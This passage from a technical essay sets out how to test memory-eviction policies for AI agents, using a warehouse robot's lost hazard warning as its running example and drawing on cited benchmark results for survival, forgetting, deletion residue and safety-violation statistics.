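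If no report of a repair arrives, the robot can request an inspection. Suppose the detour adds one minute to each delivery, a fall loses 10,000 minutes, and there is an even chance that the floor is still weak enough to collapse. Driving across to find out would lose 5,000 minutes on average and save an average of half a minute on each later delivery, so the robot would need 10,000 deliveries to recover the lost time. It would recover the time spent on a 30-minute inspection after 60 deliveries. When a hazard record grows old, the store could therefore request an inspection and evict the record only if the inspection finds the floor sound.

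## How to test an eviction policy

A safe delivery is weak evidence that the warehouse robot still has the warning about the east corridor in memory. The order may have been for another aisle, or the robot may have taken the long way for some other reason. A test of an eviction policy therefore has to measure the memory store's contents, the agent's predictions and its behaviour separately.

### What survived

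The most direct measurement is the share of hazard records still in the store at time t:

hazard survival = hazard records in the store at t / hazard records written by t

Testers should follow each record individually and count separately any hazards that the agent met but never recorded.

El Cham (2026), in *WritePolicyBench*, measured something similar on streams of 200 snapshots of software interfaces, a few of which contained breaking changes. With a budget of 10,240 bytes, a rule that stored everything until the store was full used 99.4% of the space but kept only 18.8% of the breaking changes. A rule that stored only high-priority snapshots used 33.7% of the space and kept every breaking change, so the amount of space used doesn't show how good a policy is. However, the second rule had a hint about each snapshot's value that a real agent would lack.

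El Cham's main score, F1, also falls when a store contains ordinary snapshots. One rule's F1 dropped from 0.505 to 0.155 when its budget grew tenfold, because it then had room for them. For hazards, survival alone is a clearer measure.

Coverage shows whether whole areas have disappeared:

coverage = places with at least one record in the store / places visited

A third measurement compares how common each state s is in the full history, p(s), with how common it is in the store, q(s):

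D = ½ Σₛ |p(s) − q(s)|

D is 0 if the proportions match and 1 if they don't overlap. It detects a store full of records from one busy aisle well, but it can mislead about hazards. Suppose 10 of the robot's 100,000 records describe hazards. If the rest of the store matches the history, a store that has lost all ten has a D of 0.0001, and a store of 10,000 records that has kept all ten has a D of 0.0009, so the store that kept the hazard records scores nine times worse.

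For simple rules, testers can also compare measured survival with the value from the rule's formula, since a mismatch usually means a bug. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) reports a check of this kind: a second, independent implementation gave the same answer in all 27,720 runs compared.

### What the agent predicts

If a trained network makes the predictions, its error needs a separate figure for each region g:

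error in g = (1/n) Σ |predicted outcome − actual outcome|

The sum covers n test transitions from that region. They must come from the full history or a simulator, because the store no longer contains the evicted examples. Suppose the robot predicts a reward of −1 in the corridor, where the true reward is −100, and its average error everywhere else is 0.10. If one in 10,000 test transitions comes from the corridor, the overall average error rises only to 0.11.

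For hazards that depend on chance, the useful measure is the agent's estimated accident rate divided by the true rate. A ratio of 0 means the agent predicts no danger, and an agent with a ratio well above 1 will take needless detours. Testers can calculate the true rate only where they know the hidden state, as in the Room Environment. In a real warehouse, they would have to estimate the rate from inspections.

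*Persistent Computational State* (2026) describes a direct test on world models that generate a simulated world frame by frame. With a budget of 2 MB, evicting by relevance preserved all 16 worlds and evicting by recency preserved 6. Letting the recency rule keep a larger fraction of each world's frames didn't help, because it still kept the wrong ones. The fastest rules also destroyed the most, so a test that measured only speed would have favoured them.

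### What the agent does

Behaviour needs at least three figures:

- **Violation rate:** harmful or forbidden actions / occasions when the agent could have taken one.
- **Repeat-failure rate:** accidents at places where the agent has already had one / later occasions when it could have had another there.
- **Detour cost:** (steps taken − steps on the shortest safe route) / steps on the shortest safe route.

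The repeat-failure rate measures the effect of eviction most directly, because a robot can fall for the first time without having lost any record. Detour cost detects the opposite error, which is keeping a warning that is out of date. Once builders repair the floor, the shortest safe route runs through the corridor again, and a robot that still avoids it starts to score badly. Testers also need to report how many deliveries the robot completes, because a robot that never leaves its charging point has no violations.

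### Why an average can hide a lost hazard

Average return barely changes when accidents are rare, as the comparison of replay buffers showed. Question-answering accuracy has the same weakness. If one question in 500 concerns the collapsed floor, losing that record lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. That is well within the 95% margin of error, which is about 3.5 points either way for 500 questions at 80% accuracy.

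Weighting errors by the loss they cause helps, but the total can still hide which errors an agent makes. In *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions*, Chen and Cheng (2026) simulated an agent that approves refunds and has room for only one of two notes. Over 800 cases, a rule that learned from the results of its actions had a total loss of 1,249, compared with 1,337 for a rule that learned from prediction errors, though this difference was uncertain. The first rule also issued 40 wrong refunds, compared with 24 for the second. Chen and Cheng recommend reporting protected types of error separately.

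### Comparing rules on equal terms

A fair comparison changes only the eviction rule:

1. Record a stream of experience that contains hazards at known times.
2. Feed the same stream to every rule, with the same capacity in bytes or tokens. Summaries, labels and source references count towards it.
3. Use the same retrieval method and the same model to read each store.
4. Add an agent with unlimited memory as a reference.
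5. Repeat with other streams, capacities and delays.

If performance also falls for the agent with unlimited memory, eviction can't be the whole explanation. But that agent doesn't always perform best, because a large store can contain clutter and stale records. A second useful reference is an agent that has the same capacity as the others but evicts with perfect foresight, as in *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026). The gap between this reference and the rule under test is the most that better eviction could gain at that capacity.

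*What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) shows how much a comparison can mislead when the methods have access to different facts. In each of 300 episodes, an agent received ten facts and then two questions. Huang combined five rules for keeping facts with five for selecting three of them to use. Searching the full history by similarity to the question beat using the latest facts from a five-fact store by 68.7 points. When both methods selected from the same five facts, the lead of similarity search fell to 15.5 points. The other 53.2 points came from access to facts that had been deleted from the five-fact store.

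Eviction also set a limit that better retrieval couldn't raise. When the store kept only the five latest facts, it held the answers to 46.8% of questions, and the agent found all of those answers whether it searched by shared words or with a neural network. If six or more facts had arrived since the one it needed, it scored zero. On real text from a reading-comprehension test, the neural search found more answers than the word search, but no method exceeded the share of answers still in the store.

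A test of an eviction policy has to delete records permanently as the stream arrives. Selecting records from the full history at question time is a different task. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* compares the two under random selection, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As the history grew from 64 to 1,024 events, the score of a store that permanently deleted records fell from 0.36 to 0.05, while the score of a same-sized selection from the full history stayed between 0.39 and 0.45.

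### Putting the record back

Even on equal terms, a rule that loses hazard records and causes more accidents may have lost something else that mattered. To isolate one record, testers can save the agent's complete state just before a decision and run it from there several times: with the hazard record in the store, without it, and with it restored. If V is the violation rate in each condition, the share of the damage that restoring the record repairs is

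recovery = (V without − V restored) / (V without − V with)

A fourth run should add an irrelevant record of the same length, in case any change to the store alters behaviour.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, used this design on a simulated robot that swaps two blocks. The robot succeeded in 26 of 36 episodes with its memory undisturbed and in 6 when the researchers wiped it partway through. Restoring a single 4,096-byte component raised this to 20, recovering 70% of the lost successes. Rebuilding the whole memory also gave 20, so that component accounted for everything the researchers could recover.

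The same study shows that changing a robot's memory can change its movements without leading it to the right choice. In another task, the robot had to return a block to the tray it came from. Both trays were empty, so it had to choose from memory. For each of 64 pairs, the researchers combined two different memories with the same view. The robot's movements differed in every pair, but it chose the right tray 72.9% of the time, and it was right for both memories on every attempt in only 20 pairs. At one decision in the swapping task, changing the memory altered the movements in all 24 pairs but never the choice of tray. After testers restore the warning, they should therefore check that the robot turns left, not merely that it moves differently.

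Chen's work gives a clean example of the method for language models, because restoring the rule ended the violations by GLM-5.1. An agent with a replay buffer needs an extra step, because returning a record to the buffer changes nothing until the network trains on it. Testers would have to continue training two copies of the same saved network for the same number of updates, one with the record in the buffer and one without it.

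### Checking that the record is gone

The run without the warning is valid only if no copy of the warning remains. A summary that still mentions the floor would keep the robot safe and make the eviction rule look harmless. The same check matters when memories are deleted for privacy.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in chat histories, deleted them and tried to make the agent reveal them. Their forgetting residue score is the share of codes that the agent still reveals from one layer of memory, such as the original text or the summaries. They report the layer with the highest share. When they deleted only the original text, the agent still revealed about 20% of the codes from summaries, the same as if they had deleted nothing. Rewriting, removing or redacting the summaries reduced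 this to zero. The deletion tests used 50 histories and looked only for exact codes, so they can't detect a fact that survives in other words.

A deleted fact can also survive as clues elsewhere in the agent's history. *MemCut* (2026) tests 456 secrets that an agent could infer this way. After researchers deleted each secret's disclosure and ten further turns chosen by a language model, a reader could still recover 39–76% of the secrets. A log full of unexplained detours might reveal the weak floor in the same way. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) also checks whether guesses return to memory after the deletion and reappear in a new session. Many forgetting systems fade a record's score, which fails all such tests because, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, the right query can still retrieve the record.

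An agent that never stored a fact would pass a simple deletion test. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* therefore pairs each conversation with a control version that has no request to forget. A fact counts as forgotten only if the agent gives it in the control version but not in the original. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the memory system Mem0 recalled 89.7% of the facts in the control version and forgot 8.5% on request. LangMem forgot 37.9% but preserved only 20.0% of the unrelated facts tested. A request passed in full only if the agent forgot the target, resisted attempts to extract it, could still learn similar facts and kept the unrelated ones. No system fully passed more than 1.5% of requests (2 out of 135).

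The strictest standard requires the agent to end up as if it had never seen an evicted record. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) achieves this by removing the record from the history and replaying every step since the agent first read it. Replaying clears the record's effects from summaries, plans and caches, but not from a trained network's weights, and it doesn't undo anything the agent has already done in the world.

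### Retention, retrieval or use

With the record's location known, testers can trace a failure to its stage. An agent acts correctly on a record with a probability of roughly

P(retained) × P(retrieved, if retained) × P(used correctly, if retrieved)

The table shows how to separate the three for the robot. In the third column, a tester gives the warning directly to the model.

| Warning in the store? | Robot retrieves it? | Robot avoids the corridor when shown it? | What failed |
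|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Retention |
| Yes | No | Yes | Retrieval |
| Yes | Yes | No | Use |
| No | No | No | Retention and use |

In the last case, a better eviction rule would not have prevented the fall.

The share of errors caused by eviction varies greatly between tests. In Huang's small store, all 319 retrieval failures were caused by eviction. When Huang added a small language model to answer 300 of the questions, the fact was missing for 158, and the model got another 38 wrong despite having it. *Dude, Where's My State?* describes long calculations in which each step may need earlier results. With LRU and the two smaller capacities tested, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus always made their first mistake at the first step that needed a missing result. With a capacity of 32, nothing was missing and accuracy reached 92.5%, so eviction can't explain the remaining errors.

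*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that 61–62% of errors in three memory systems occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant record. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that missed retrieval was the most common error, but failure to use a retrieved record became more common as systems improved. It also counts damaged records separately, such as a long code with its end cut off. To see whether a record had any effect, *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compares each answer with the same model's answer without memory.

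A drop in performance may not involve memory. In *SEAGym* (2026), faulty software around the model crashed 66 attempts by one saved version of an agent. The agent solved only 6 of 80 earlier tasks, which looked like severe forgetting, but it solved 38 more after the software was repaired.

### Fixed streams and free-running agents

Testing eviction policies on the same recorded stream makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out how an agent's choices affect what it later records. When robots act on their own memories, one that lost a warning and one that kept it will have different histories after a few weeks. Any difference between their memory stores then reflects both the eviction policy and the routes they took.

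Checking an agent's memory at random times can make a bad eviction rule look good. In the original warehouse example, the FIFO robot kept each warning for 20 deliveries and then fell again on the next one. Testers who checked its store at random times would find a hazard record about 95% of the time, because each fall adds a new one. Testers can expose the problem by tracking each record from when it is written and reporting repeat failures alongside record survival.

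Fixed streams are better for measuring what a rule deletes, and free runs are better for measuring the damage those deletions do. Free runs should test every rule on copies of the same saved agent, with the same orders and random events. Even this may not be enough on physical robots. When Zhang and colleagues repeated identical movements on a two-armed robot, the results differed, and changing the random seed altered the robot's planned actions about nine times as much as changing its memory did.

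Ordinary operating logs can't replace either test. In one of Chen and Cheng's simulations, an agent's logs recorded whether a batch of goods was sound only if the agent had retested it. As a result, 12 of the 18 combinations of situation and choice had no recorded outcome, even though Chen and Cheng had chosen at random which records to keep. Similarly, a robot that avoids the corridor produces no evidence about what would happen there.

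### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose an agent completes n independent episodes without a violation. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit on the true rate for a medical trial with no adverse events, and the same formula applies here:

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. If the true rate were higher than the limit, the chance of n clean episodes would be less than 5%. A common approximation of the limit is 3/n, known as the rule of three.

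Chen ran 27 episodes per model in each condition, and GLM-5.1 broke no rules in its 27 episodes after compaction. This puts an upper limit of 10.5% on its violation rate. The seven models together had no violations in 189 episodes when the rule was fully visible, which gives an upper limit of 1.6%. Both limits are too low because each set of 27 episodes was nine tasks repeated three times. If the repeats always gave the same result, there would be only nine independent trials, and the limit for GLM-5.1 would be 28%.

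Showing that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 episodes without a violation. One violation raises the number needed to about 4,700. Comparing two rules takes far more episodes. If one rule causes an accident in 1 episode in 1,000 and the other in 1 in 2,000, testers need about 47,000 episodes with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Planting hazards

Testers can reduce these numbers by making the dangerous situation happen. The overall violation rate is

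P(violation) = P(encounter) × P(violation, given an encounter)

If the corridor is the shortest route for one order in 100, the robot must take it on fewer than 10% of those orders to keep the overall rate below 1 in 1,000. Testing 29 such orders is enough to show this with 95% confidence if the robot never takes the corridor, compared with 2,995 ordinary orders.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail. Their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 ordinary episodes, after only 300,000 episodes of training. By starting from the conditions the network rated most dangerous, they typically found a fall within 33. They also converted results from chosen conditions back into an ordinary failure rate:

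estimated rate = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is how often condition x occurs normally, and q is how often it occurs in the test. If corridor orders make up 1% of normal work and half of the test, each has a weight of 0.02. Five falls in 100 test episodes then give an estimated rate of 0.001.

The network learned from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, on the assumption that they failed in similar ways. Eviction makes that assumption less reliable, because a robot that has lost its record of a weak floor may fall in places it handled well earlier, when its falls came from not yet having encountered such a floor.

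Planted hazards don't test for dangers that the testers didn't think of, and the calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how often encounters happen. Planting too many hazards also changes what the store keeps. For example, a reservoir could easily lose all of ten records of early falls but would almost certainly keep some of a hundred. Testers should plant hazard records at a realistic frequency and add extra encounters only to the decisions they test.

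The wording of the records also affects test results. When Huang marked irrelevant facts with a fixed label, one selection rule gained 9 to 10 points on questions that gave no clue to the right fact. If every planted warning contains the word "danger", a rule that matches that word could be mistaken for one that identifies hazards by their meaning.

### What existing tests measure

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, present SeqMem-Eval, which tests an agent's memory repeatedly as it works through a sequence of tasks. Let A(i, m) be 1 if the agent solves task i with its memory as it was at step m. Two of the measures are averages over the tasks, comparing step i with a point t steps later:

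backward transfer = average of A(i, i + t) − A(i, i)

forgetting = average of the best A(i, m) from m = i to i + t, minus A(i, i + t)

If later records help an agent solve one of two old tasks but make it fail the other, backward transfer is zero because the gain and loss cancel, while forgetting is 0.5 because it counts only the loss. On simulated household tasks with Qwen3-8B, the memory system G-Memory raised overall accuracy from 52.9% to 62.9%, but its running accuracy fell 24.6 points from its peak. Forgetting generally grew with the number of intervening tasks.

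SeqMem-Eval would detect a memory store that loses old skills. But it doesn't compare eviction rules at equal capacity, and it scores a failed household task the same as a disaster.

Part of the benchmark MemoryAgentBench is intended to test "selective forgetting". The agent reads a numbered list of facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and must answer questions using the newest. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a simple program that keeps only the latest statement about each subject. It answered 80.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For another 67 of the 800 questions, the program could reach the official answer only by using overwritten facts. In one case, the list later gave India's capital as Grosseto, but the expected answer was New Delhi.

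LongMemEval, a widely used set of 500 questions about past conversations, also includes some about facts that have changed. Both benchmarks can show whether an agent uses current information, but *Harness the Memory* (2026) notes that a system can do well on MemoryAgentBench's version of the task without removing anything. The newest record can also be misleading when a hazard depends on chance.

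The timing of evidence in LongMemEval can also make some rules look better than they are. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) tested which 30 records different rules would remove first. Rules based on low use, or on a mix of similarity and recency, selected needed records at most 11% as often as chance would. Removing the newest records first was much more destructive, because the needed evidence tends to come late in the conversation. The result would reverse if the needed record came early, such as a hazard recorded in the robot's first week.

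Results from any of these tests also depend on memory settings that reports may leave out. Zhu, Sun and colleagues argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) that two models' scores, such as 62 and 58, can be used to compare the models only if both ran under the same conditions, including the same memory policy. Otherwise, the comparison is between combinations of model and memory. Memory settings can change scores substantially, as they did when GPT-5.3-Codex was tested at different compaction thresholds. A report of an eviction test should include the memory capacity, what the agent writes, when and how it evicts or summarises, how it retrieves, and whether records last from one episode to the next.
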